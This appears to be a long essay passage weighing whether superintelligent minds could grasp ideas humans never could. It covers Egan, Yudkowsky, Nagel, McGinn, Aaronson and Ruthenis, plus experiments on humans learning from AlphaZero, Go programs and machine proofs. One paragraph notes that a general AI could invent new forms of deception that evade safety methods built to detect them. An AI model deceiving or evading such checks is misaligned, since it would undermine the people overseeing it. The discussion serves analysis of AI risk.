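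Another reader doubted that Turing universality mattered in practice. Earthworms have neurons and sensors as we do, so by the same argument they should be able to understand us in theory. They can't, because their brains are far simpler, and aliens with much more complex brains might think in ways that we can't grasp. We can make the same point by giving an ant unlimited patience and a version of Egan's notebook, an endless surface on which to leave scent marks. If time and storage were all that a mind lacked, the ant should eventually understand algebra.

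Defenders of the threshold reply that it concerns what a mind can learn to do, and nobody can teach an ant to use the notebook. An ant's neurons might in principle support any computation if someone rewired them, but the ant can't learn to carry out arbitrary rules, whereas people can and even invented the idea of doing so.

This is a good answer to the ant example, but it weakens the analogy. Turing's result is about machines that can run any program they are given. It doesn't show that every mind that can learn some abstract ideas can learn all of them. That would require a separate theorem about learning, and the one in *Schild's Ladder* is fictional.

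In 2011 a commenter on LessWrong illustrated the gap by writing that you could train some people to carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine but could never teach them linear algebra. The steps are not very demanding, since a universal machine that Yurii Rogozhin published in 1996 needs only 22 rules. A person who follows the rules faithfully can do any calculation in linear algebra, given time, without learning what a vector is. The commenter thought that you could probably train even a chimpanzee to simulate a human brain, given infinite time and paper, but that there was still a huge jump in ability between chimpanzees and humans.

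A third reader of Blackford's blog questioned the claim that minds differ only in speed and stored facts. The chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka ran on the same hardware, but Rybka was rated about 400 points higher, which under the usual rating formula means it would score about 91% in a match between them. Its advantage came from better methods, which are neither speed nor facts. Egan could accept this and add that methods can go into the notebook too. A patient chess player could read how Rybka evaluates a position and understand it. Inventing Rybka would be harder, but Egan's claim is only about what we could follow if somebody explained it.

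### Running a greater mind by hand

It seems a human could match an alien by writing down a complete description of the alien's brain, then working out by hand what each part does next until the alien has finished its thought. This would take absurdly long, but a human could do every step.

But a human who runs an alien's mind by hand needn't understand the result. The philosopher John Searle illustrated this in 1980 with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book that tells him which symbols to hand back for those he receives. People outside think they are talking to a fluent speaker, but the man has no idea what the conversation is about. Searle wanted to show that running a program is never enough for understanding, and many philosophers reject that conclusion. Some of them reply that the whole system of man, rules and paper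 understands Chinese. That reply doesn't help Egan, because even on this view the man himself doesn't understand.

Egan imagined a conversation rather than this kind of simulation. The aliens explain things and we take notes. This assumes instead that any idea breaks down into steps a human can follow. Mathematical proofs make this assumption seem plausible. A person who can see that each line follows from earlier ones can check a proof of any length, even if they can hold only a few lines in memory at a time.

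But someone can check every line of a proof and still not see why the theorem is true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases, which a computer checked. A reader who worked through all of them would know that four colours are enough, but might still feel they didn't know why.

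Harald Striepe made a related objection on Blackford's blog. He argued that conscious understanding requires modeling many things at once, so it takes a certain amount of working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. A notebook adds storage but doesn't increase how much the reader can consider at the same time.

Whether this matters depends on how the idea is organised. Suppose an idea has 64 parts and a person can think about four things at once. If every part interacts with every other in its own way, there are 2,016 pairs to consider, and no group of parts can be summarised as a unit. Now suppose the parts form 16 groups of four, these groups form four larger groups, and each group acts on the others as a unit. Then there are only 126 pairs to consider, and the person never has to think about more than four things at once. Psychologists call this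 grouping *chunking*, and people do it all the time. A chess master, for example, can see eight pieces as one familiar formation.

Much of the world does seem to come in groups like these. People can predict the path of a ball without following its atoms, and understand a market without knowing each trader. If everything worth understanding is organised this way, Egan's notebook may be enough. But that would depend on the world as much as on minds, and scientists have naturally had most success with the parts that people can break down. Nobody knows whether some important ideas can't be broken down any further and are too big for a human to take in at once.

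### Yudkowsky and the Rubik's Cube

In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that some insights are impossible to understand "without having a brain of sufficient size and sufficient design". He doubts that there is any maximum, and says that if there is one, humans haven't reached it. He adds that Egan seems to believe the opposite.

Yudkowsky thinks the idea of such a threshold explains the software character in *Permutation City*. After mastering the science of the brain, the character writes over 300 comic operas and contributes new results to a branch of mathematics. He then takes up carving table legs, and has made 162,329 of them. The program that governs his interests has made him find this work deeply satisfying. The passage horrified Yudkowsky, who read it as a prediction that minds would run out of worthwhile things to do. He argues that if minds can grow, new kinds of challenge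 will keep coming within reach. A reader replied that the character hasn't run out of worthwhile things to do, since the program picks his hobbies at random.

Yudkowsky's main example is the Rubik's Cube. A person who solves one for the first time can learn ideas that apply far beyond the puzzle, such as that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone. Another is *parity*, a property that no legal move can change, which explains why some arrangements are impossible. As a child, Yudkowsky spent months on a cube that was unsolvable because somebody had reassembled it wrongly. He is willing to bet that nobody could train a chimpanzee to solve a cube, let alone to understand parity. More time or notebooks wouldn't help, because a chimpanzee lacks the kind of brain that could use them.

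Egan can agree with all of this, since he places the threshold between chimpanzees and humans. *Complex Novelty* asserts that there are levels above humans but puts off arguing for them, calling the topic too deep for the post.

Yudkowsky offers a mathematical reason to think that new insights never run out. Consider every Turing machine with a given number of internal states that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. The *busy beaver* number is the largest number of steps that any of them takes. It is 1, 6, 21 and 107 for machines with one to four states. For five states it is 47,176,870, which an online collaboration proved in 2024. No single program can calculate the whole series, so Yudkowsky suggests that the longest-running machine of each larger size behaves in a new and interesting way that earlier lessons don't cover. He grants that this is suggestive but not conclusive.

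The example doesn't count against Egan, though, because there can be endless things to learn even if a single kind of learner can learn any of them. Yudkowsky himself writes that someone with unlimited time would eventually notice the champion of every size.

### Differences among people

If brains of different design can understand different things, some sign of this might appear among humans. Einstein could explain relativity to other physicists, which fits the threshold claim. But many people never learn calculus however hard they try, and some adults have intellectual disabilities that seem to put quantum field theory permanently out of reach. Sceptics ask what level of intelligence a person needs to be able to understand everything, and why someone just below that level can't.

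One reply is that the threshold lies within the human species. To use a notebook, a person has to manipulate symbols reliably enough to get from one line to the next. A few people can't do this, and everyone who can is over the threshold. This keeps the threshold sharp, though it makes the claim less flattering.

Another argument is that most human differences are obstacles to learning, not limits on understanding. A person with a short attention span may never master quantum field theory, but neither will a person who can't afford the textbooks, and that doesn't mean the second person lacks the ability to understand it. Critics answer that attention is part of intelligence, so a short attention span does limit what a person can understand. This is partly a dispute about what "intelligence" means, but separating obstacles from limits also makes the threshold claim hard to test, because its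 defenders can attribute any failure to attention, motivation or time.

A better test would follow people's progress over long periods. If Egan is right, slow learners should eventually reach the same level as fast ones, but if he is wrong, some should level off below it. Short studies can't distinguish these outcomes, because a student who scores 26 out of 100 after 100 hours might be on course for 95 after 1,000 hours or about to stall at 40. In the hardest subjects, it might take centuries to tell whether a slow learner had stalled.

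### Dogs, fish and permanent nine-year-olds

People who believe in further levels often say that a superintelligence might be to us as we are to dogs. One defender of Egan asked what is to dogs as dogs are to us. If the answer is fish, they don't seem to find dogs incomprehensible, because they don't try to comprehend anything. On this view, comprehension begins with language and other systems of symbols, so animals don't have a lower level of comprehension from which we could extrapolate to a level above ours.

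One of Blackford's readers supported Egan by citing a related argument from the philosopher Donald Davidson. In a 1974 essay, Davidson argued that we would have no reason to call something a language if we could not translate it into ours. On this view, if aliens are recognisably thinking and talking, we can translate them, given time. But the argument applies best to beings whose whole language is beyond us. Aliens could discuss the weather and the price of fuel with us intelligibly and still have a science we couldn't follow.

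Thomas Nagel answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) with an example about people rather than animals. He imagined adults with a permanent mental age of nine. They can speak and reason, so the concept of comprehension plainly applies to them, but they will never understand general relativity. If everyone else disappeared, relativity would still be true, and a philosopher among them who said nothing was beyond their understanding would be mistaken. Nagel thought we might be in the same position relative to some higher kind of mind.

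A supporter of Egan can reply that Nagel's example assumes what it should prove. Real nine-year-olds learn, and if Nagel's people could use a notebook and had thousands of years, perhaps they would eventually get to relativity. If they never could, they haven't mastered abstract reasoning. But "mastered" must then mean more than being able to reason with symbols, since Nagel's people can do that. If it means being able to understand whatever can be understood, the threshold claim is true by definition, and whether humans have crossed the threshold becomes an open question.

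### A single case

People usually compare humans with chimpanzees to argue that one species can be on a different level of understanding from another. The two species are closely related, and their brains are built on much the same plan, though a human's is roughly three times as large. Yet only humans have developed algebra and space travel. If a modest biological change made such a difference, another might do the same.

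Kruel questioned this inference in a 2011 post on LessWrong about the disagreement between Egan and Yudkowsky. He pointed out that the inference rests on one case, which looks more like an outlier than the rule. As far as he could tell, echolocation and eyes had evolved gradually, without any comparable leap. He asked why we should think any level exists that is as incomprehensible to us as higher mathematics is to chimpanzees. Unlike in his comment the year before, he wrote that he did not doubt that superhuman AI was possible. He only doubted that it would be incomprehensible in some deeper sense than being faster or better informed.

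It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to the brain. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave many tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but much better on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. Children of that age have hardly begun to benefit from schooling, so this is weak evidence about adults. Still, it suggests that people owe some of their lead over chimpanzees to their skill at learning from one another and to the knowledge earlier generations left them.

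One of Kruel's readers replied by comparing two hypotheses. The first is that there is only one level of general intelligence, which happens to be the level apes needed to start farming and build a civilisation. The second is that there are many levels, and apes became cleverer until they passed the one that makes farming possible. The reader thought that only the first hypothesis requires a remarkable coincidence.

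A similar argument is that humans are probably about as stupid as a species can be and still build civilisations, because they built them very soon, by the standards of evolution, after they became clever enough. There is no reason to expect the first species to build cities to be the best possible thinker, just as the first animals to crawl onto land were not the best possible walkers.

These arguments are strong evidence against the idea that humans are near the limit of *performance*, but weaker evidence against Egan's view, because crossing a threshold and reaching the top level can be the same event. The first universal computers were slow and unreliable and had very little memory by modern standards, but in principle they could carry out any computation that a later machine can. Their designers had only just managed to build a universal machine, yet there was no higher level of universality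 to reach. If understanding works in the same way, then the ability that made civilisation possible would also be the highest level of understanding, and there would be no coincidence to explain.

The chimpanzee comparison can't settle whether there are more thresholds above the one humans have crossed. People will see that threshold as the only one if they already accept the analogy with computers, and otherwise as one of several. The comparison does show that evolution can produce a large gap in understanding without a large change in the brain, so a further gap would not have to involve an utterly alien kind of mind.

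### Truths closed to human minds

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Colin McGinn hold that humans have not crossed any final threshold. They argue that the human mind, like any other product of evolution, is good at some things and incapable of others.

Chomsky divides the questions we can't yet answer into *problems*, which people could solve, and *mysteries*, which are beyond them. Rats can learn many mazes but could never learn to turn right at every junction whose number is prime, because they can't form the idea of a prime number. Chomsky sees no reason to think humans are different in principle. He argues that the inborn structure that lets a mind form certain kinds of theory quickly must also make other kinds inaccessible to it.

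In a 1989 paper, McGinn called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't produce an understanding of that property. He argued that we are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. We learn about our experiences through introspection, which doesn't reveal the brain, and about the brain through perception, which only represents it in terms of things in space. We never perceive anything there that makes consciousness intelligible. McGinn thought that theorising wouldn't help, because the concepts we introduce to explain what we perceive are modelled on what we perceive. He concluded that consciousness has a natural explanation that we will never understand, though other minds might find it easy.

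This is the reverse of the scene in *Permutation City*, where one man works out the nature of consciousness in 67 years. The weak point in McGinn's argument is the step about theorising, because physicists have introduced concepts, such as curved spacetime and quantum states, that are very unlike anything people perceive. The failure to explain consciousness so far is compatible with closure, but one would also expect it from a hard problem that people have studied scientifically for little more than a century.

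Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. A monkey can't understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer. But we understand, or can at least state, the questions that McGinn and Chomsky call mysteries, and Dennett knew of no animal in that position. His objection doesn't rule out other questions that we can't even ask. If there are any, nobody could give an example, so the most worrying kind of closure is also the hardest to find evidence for.

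The two sides may also disagree about what counts as understanding. Chomsky has argued that scientists lowered their aims after Newton. Earlier thinkers wanted to understand the world as a mechanism, like a clock, whose parts push one another. Newton's gravity acted across empty space, which he himself found absurd, and physicists gradually settled for understanding their theories rather than the world. By this newer standard, someone who can do the tensor calculus and say what it predicts understands general relativity, and Egan's series of simple steps can get them there. The same person might still fail the older standard, as Newton did with gravity. Egan's claim is much more plausible if the newer standard is right.

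### Ruthenis and all-or-nothing generality

Egan's threshold is supposed to be reassuring, since it means that no future being will be beyond our comprehension. Thane Ruthenis, who works on keeping advanced AI systems to the goals people intend, used a very similar premise in 2023 to argue that we should worry. He thinks that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, and that one that acquires it will suddenly become far more capable.

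Ruthenis starts, as Egan does, from Turing universality, where a machine that just misses the requirements is fundamentally weaker than one that meets them. He argues that people can model any mathematical object, and can group complicated things into simpler ones that obey new rules. For example, the rules of grammar don't explain how a plot works, but people can learn both. He thinks any successful agent must be able to do this, because it is smaller than the world it lives in and has to summarise that world without knowing in advance what kinds of summary it will need. Like Egan, he regards memory and speed as quantitative limits that pen and paper can help to overcome.

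Ruthenis adds a requirement that Egan doesn't mention, which is that a general intelligence must be able to use its new models to make plans. For example, people who hear the rules of an unfamiliar game can work out some good strategies before playing it. He says a system without this ability can only combine ready-made ways of solving problems, although with enough of them it may look general. He thought the language models of 2023 were probably of this kind, but conceded that it was very hard to tell from the outside.

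If Ruthenis is right, researchers who study systems below the threshold will learn the wrong lessons. For example, a safety method might find the part of a network that handles deception and switch it off, but a general intelligence could invent a new way to deceive that the method was never designed to find. Ruthenis allows for a period when a system is general but still weak, just as humans with modern brains lived by hunting and gathering for many thousands of years. He expects this period to be short and easy to miss, because developers would already be giving the system much more computing power than a minimal general intelligence needs.

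Critics of Ruthenis deny that any threshold is left to cross. Computers became universal in the 1940s, and programmers have since combined them with planning methods in many ways. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI plans with every computable model of the world, but practical approximations to it haven't been especially impressive. Most progress has come from better algorithms and more computing power, which are both matters of degree.

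Another reply is that smooth growth can look like a threshold. Suppose that each insight leads on average to *r* further insights, each of those leads to *r* more, and so on. One insight then produces a total of

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*).

The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *r* reaches 1, the total has no limit. The system changes gradually as *r* rises, but its results go from modest to enormous over a small range of *r*. If generality is like this, animals and early AI systems can have some of it, and humans may have a great deal but still less than is possible.

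Ruthenis's premise also doesn't fully support his conclusion. Humans are his main example of general intelligence, and no individual human can take over the world, so generality alone would give a machine the kind of mind that people already have. To explain why the machine would quickly become more powerful than we are, Ruthenis appeals to the speed, memory and training it would have from the start. Egan thought a patient person could make up for these same differences.

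## Understanding in principle and in practice

Suppose Egan is right that a patient person with a large enough notebook could come to understand anything that any other mind understands. People would then equal a much faster mind in what they could eventually understand. But people have deadlines and die after about 80 years, so it matters how long the understanding would take.

### How long patience has to last

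A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person does a year's worth of thinking in about 32 seconds. While the person sleeps for eight hours, it can do more than 900 years' worth. If the person then takes ten seconds to ask a question, the mind waits the equivalent of nearly four months.

Running another mind by hand would take far longer. In a 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 arithmetic operations per second are enough to match what a human brain can do. A person doing one operation a second would need 10^15 seconds, or about 32 million years, to simulate one second of such a system.

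The estimate is very uncertain. Carlsmith's calculations based on how neurons work mostly gave between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second, which means about 320,000 to 3.2 billion years of work by hand. He also gave a probability of up to 10% that the true requirement is above 10^21. One operation a second is optimistic, since multiplying two long numbers on paper takes minutes.

However, Egan's aliens explain their ideas to us, and an explanation can be much shorter than the thinking behind it. Andrew Wiles worked for seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but other specialists checked it in months. Even so, a fast mind could produce explanations faster than anyone could read them. If it thought a million times faster than we do and wrote one book for every year it experienced, it would finish about 2,700 books a day. Reading one day's output at a book a day would take about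 seven and a half years.

### Aaronson and slow motion

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends a view close to Egan's. He was responding to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had predicted that by about 2045 people would upload their brains to computers and live for ever. Aaronson thought that human-level AI was probably centuries or millennia away, but he accepted that superintelligent machines were compatible with the known laws of physics. The one idea he had "real trouble with" was that future AI beings would be as far beyond our comprehension as we are beyond a dog's.

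His reason comes from the theory of computation. A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no tape to write on. It can't check whether the brackets match in expressions of every length, because with enough open brackets it loses count. A Turing machine can keep count on its tape. Mathematicians can define machines as far above Turing machines as Turing machines are above finite automata, but nobody knows how to build one. Aaronson concludes that Turing universality is a ceiling on what machines can compute.

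He grants that a human who thought ten thousand times faster than we do would be "a pretty impressive fellow", but he says we could still understand the history of such beings "by playing it in extreme slow motion". At that ratio, one day of their history would take about 27 years to play back, and a person who watched constantly from birth to age 80 would see about three days of it.

Understanding in slow motion also works only for events that are over. A historian can spend ten years studying a battle that lasted an afternoon, but a general who took that long to understand the enemy's first move would lose. Egan himself made an exception for responding to events in real time, which competition, negotiation and war all require.

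### How differences of degree add up

A deadline can turn a difference in speed into a difference between success and failure. If a design takes a person 100 years, a machine that works ten thousand times faster finishes it in under four days. Someone who saw only the results would conclude that the machine could do the task and the person couldn't.

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that physics allows minds tens of thousands of times faster than ours, and possibly millions or billions of times faster. Such minds would never need to sleep, and could copy themselves and trade experiences. Yudkowsky and Soares think a strong advantage in just one or two of these respects might be decisive.

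Thinking faster doesn't speed everything up, though. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to an hour and 12 minutes, which is only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour. Similarly, a civilisation that thought a thousand times faster than ours would still have to wait for some experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that cleverer researchers learn more from each experiment and run more of them at once. Speed should still help much more in mathematics or programming than in breeding cattle.

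Limited working memory also slows people down. Suppose a researcher has notes on 1,000 findings, two of which together would explain a disease. Comparing all 499,500 pairs at one minute each would take about four years of full-time work. Most people would never start, because neither note gives them a reason to look at the other. A mind that could hold all 1,000 findings in view might notice the connection immediately. This would look like genius to the researcher, although anyone could understand the connection after hearing about it.

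Copying helps with some tasks more than others. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, considers looking up a single fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately would find it only slightly sooner than one person. Copies are more useful when the work divides into parts, and they don't have to be trained separately. A medical school has to train each surgeon for years, but a company that has trained one good program can run it on every computer it owns. Copies with the same training would also misunderstand one another less often than human colleagues do, though they might all make the same mistakes.

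LessWrong commenters argued against Egan in 2011, when they discussed his hostile remarks on John Baez's blog. The discussion took place in *What To Do*, a thread Kruel had started about Baez's decision to work on environmental problems rather than AI. One commenter thought Egan dismissed the danger because he assumed that all minds face the same basic limits on computing. Another replied that even "extreme confidence in the impossibility of qualitative superintelligence" would not rule out an explosion in what AI can do, because AI systems could still be millions of times faster than people, multiply by copying, coordinate better than any human group, and match the best performer in every field. This commenter added that economic growth sped up enormously in the Industrial Revolution, although human brains stayed the same.

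The first commenter agreed and pointed out that Egan's own fiction sometimes includes civilisations that others can't reach because they run at such different speeds. The reply is logically correct, but it doesn't show that an explosion is likely.

A third commenter in the thread thought Egan was assuming that people would always have software tools good enough to keep up with any AI. Tools narrow the gap in calculation and memory. But if a tool does most of the thinking, its owner is like a client whose lawyer can win a case that the client doesn't understand. The owner also still makes decisions at human speed.

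### Is it only better equipment?

One recent critic concludes that "superintelligence" is the wrong word. Researchers who use it often suggest that future machines will think in ways humans cannot, but the advantages they list are mostly speed, memory and the ability to share knowledge between copies. The critic regards these as better equipment for the kind of thinking humans already do.

This view rests on a theory that intelligence consists of resolving conflicts and gaps in information when resources are limited. According to the theory, there are exactly eight ways to do this, so extra speed and memory would make a machine better at all eight but would not let it discover a ninth. The critic also argues that we should not call a machine's answer intelligent if the machine could never explain it to a human, however much time they had.

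Even if the list of eight is complete, it doesn't limit how good a mind can be. Chess has only a few kinds of move, and beginners who know them all still play far worse than Magnus Carlsen. The weakness of the point about explanation is that it rules out qualitative superiority by definition. A group of chimpanzees could use the same rule to decide that algebra isn't intelligent. They could also describe humans as chimpanzees with better equipment, since our brains are larger versions of much the same organ.

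Much of this disagreement is about words. Good and Bostrom defined their machines by what the machines could do, and the critic accepts that AI will outperform people at many tasks and could be very dangerous. People who are outperformed would get little comfort from hearing that they share a basic ability with the machines. The word "equipment" can also mislead, because it suggests something a person could borrow, like a crane, and nobody can borrow a brain that runs a million times faster.

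Part of the disagreement is real, however. If machines differ from us only in equipment, people should be able to understand anything that machines discover, given a good explanation and enough time. The critic also expects AI systems to go wrong in familiar ways, such as following conflicting orders to a disastrous conclusion, which researchers can study in advance. But if people could never understand some machine thinking, there may be faults that nobody could recognise. Experiments can show whether people learn from machines that already outperform them, though they can't settle what people could understand with unlimited time.

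### Learning a strategy from machines

In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could learn a strategy that they rarely found for themselves. Their 1,155 participants played a game in which they made ten moves through a network and gained or lost points on each. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. Most people avoid losses, so they never reached them.

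The researchers arranged the players in chains of five generations, and players could watch others from the generation before theirs. In 15 of the chains all the players were human, and only one of the 600 people in them discovered the best strategy. In the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were AI programs that had found the strategy in training. People in all of these chains learned it from the programs. Nine chains kept it in every later generation, even though those generations had only human players, and the other six lost it. Between 30% and 50% of the people in the later generations described accepting losses when they wrote down how they played, which suggests that many were doing more than copying moves.

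This supports Egan, because the strategy was easy to pass on once someone had it. The result is weaker evidence that people couldn't have found the strategy alone. The first human players tried only six networks in their five minutes of individual practice, while the programs trained on 1,000, so the people had little chance to be patient. The game was also simple enough to explain in a sentence. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast it with AlphaFold, whose success with proteins has not yet given people any new intuition for the problem.

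### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess is a harder test. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts could nevertheless be decoded from the activity in its neural network. This fits Egan's view that different minds end up with the same basic tools, at least when they work on the same problem.

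Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. The network turns each position into a long list of numbers. For a given position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse one that it had considered. They then looked for a list of weights, *v*, such that

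*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's numbers on the chosen and the rejected line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. They preferred lists with few non-zero weights. Such a list picks out something that the chosen line has more of, such as active pieces. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

To find out which candidate concepts could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and tested it on new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then compared the rest with the network's activity on grandmasters' games and removed 27.1% of them as not new enough, which left 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

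The pupils were four of the best players in the world. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, but without a description of the concepts. Finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

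| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, so in one continuation White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster missed the idea but called it "clever" after seeing it, and the player's score on that concept rose from zero to two out of four.

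Each step of the puzzle is easy to follow and only the combination is surprising, which fits Egan's remark that advanced work is mostly simple steps with unfamiliar ideas. But the evidence that the grandmasters learned the concepts is weak. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. The gain is less certain than that suggests, because this pattern of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation.

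There was also no control group, so some of the gain may have come from differences in puzzle difficulty or from learning to expect strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this but think it less likely with players who already search for unusual ideas. But the scoring may also have missed some learning, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

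The study couldn't have found a concept beyond human understanding, because the researchers had already discarded whatever the weaker program failed to learn. It does show how far people are from matching AlphaZero in practice. Even after the lesson, four of the world's best players missed more than half of the puzzles. Schut and colleagues also point out that a lesson can't transfer AlphaZero's computing power, which it uses to find the right plan in positions no one has prepared for it.

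### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have had longer to learn from machines. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, with help from a move that the program estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. The next year, a stronger version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. Ke said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. Within months, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games, beat that version 89–11.

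Human players improved when they got similar programs of their own. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that the quality of professional players' moves was roughly flat until a free program came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and levelled off, with the largest gains among younger players. Other things changed in those years too, but a study by Shin and colleagues suggests that the programs were the likely cause. Players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

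The programs' effect on the opening was smaller than Ke's remark would suggest. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had disrupted how people open the game only modestly and briefly. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites evidence that human moves had been getting closer to those of a strong program over the past 300 years, and did so much faster after 2017. Egan could take this as support, since people were apparently coming to play more like the machines before they had any to learn from. But that change took centuries, while AlphaGo Zero taught itself the game in days.

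Learning from Go programs hasn't closed the gap in strength. By Beheim's figures, no human has been rated above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. If the ratings are on the same scale, the best human would win about one game in 1,600. Players can understand many of the programs' ideas and still lose, because they also have to find the right idea in each new position before their time runs out.

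### Following proofs found by machines

Mathematics suits Egan's patient reader better than Go does, because it has no opponent and usually no time limit. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so mathematicians can be sure that a theorem is true before anyone understands why.

People have sometimes made a machine's proof easier to understand after it was found. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a claim from the 1930s that a short list of rules is enough to define the algebra of logic. The proof was short enough to check by hand, but readers could learn little from its formulas about why it worked. Ingo Dahn and Louis Kauffman later rewrote it in forms that were easier to follow.

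Something similar happened in January 2026 with a problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. AI systems from OpenAI and the start-up Harmonic had produced a proof in Lean, and Nat Sothanaphan translated it into ordinary mathematical language so that more people could read it. Both cases support Egan's view, since people could understand what the machines had found. But the proofs were fairly short, so they are weak evidence of whether people could keep up with long proofs arriving every day.

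A proof can be too long for any person to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a search program to find out whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for those up to 7,825. The proof is about 200 terabytes, or roughly 100 billion printed pages, and would take about 190,000 years to read at a minute per page. Every step is elementary, so Egan's patient reader could follow all of it.

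## Whether a mind can outgrow its human origins

The search program that settled the colouring problem worked on a question that mathematicians had posed, using rules of logic that people had written down. According to the human-origins argument, AI will always depend on people's ideas in this way.

Kruel's comment of 2010 only sketches the argument. A fuller version has three premises and a conclusion:

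1. An AI system's starting concepts, training data and tests of success come from people.
2. A system that revises itself can reach only what its concepts let it express and its tests count as an improvement.
3. Real discovery takes blind trial against the world, which cleverness can't skip.
4. So a machine that people build can't improve itself far beyond human ideas.

The third premise comes from Kruel's comparison of scientific progress with evolution. The psychologist Donald Campbell had defended a similar view in 1960. On this view, people who go beyond what they know can't rely on their knowledge to guide them, because if it could, they would not be going beyond it. They have to guess, and testing their guesses against the world shows which are good. In 1928, for example, Alexander Fleming noticed that a stray mould had killed the bacteria in one of his dishes, which led to penicillin.

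Kruel's comment also supports the second premise. People change their minds about what they are trying to achieve, and Kruel thought this was essential to how they learn. A perfectly single-minded hunter would go on chasing game even after he had built a supermarket. A machine that judges every change to itself by its makers' idea of success would likewise keep pursuing its original goal.

### Chollet on culture and civilisation

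François Chollet's November 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, gives the argument a different basis. Chollet thinks most human intelligence lies outside the brain. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary, in which the brain is one piece of a system that also includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. He doubts that a human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would survive more than a few days. He also quotes Stephen Jay Gould's remark that people as talented as Einstein have almost certainly lived and died in cotton fields and sweatshops.

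Chollet concludes that the environment, not the brain, is currently the bottleneck. If he is right, a machine with a better brain would still be stuck near the level of the civilisation around it.

Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owners almost supernatural control over their surroundings. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky called this a "good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee."

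An experiment from the 1930s supports Yudkowsky. Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son for nine months and treated the two as similarly as they could. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never said a word. She grew up in the same culture as the boy but lacked the kind of brain that could absorb it. Ability therefore depends on both culture and the brain, and a better brain might get more out of the same culture.

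A language model doesn't start from nothing either, since it learns from civilisation's written record. The main things it lacks are a body, laboratories and money, and people are now supplying them.

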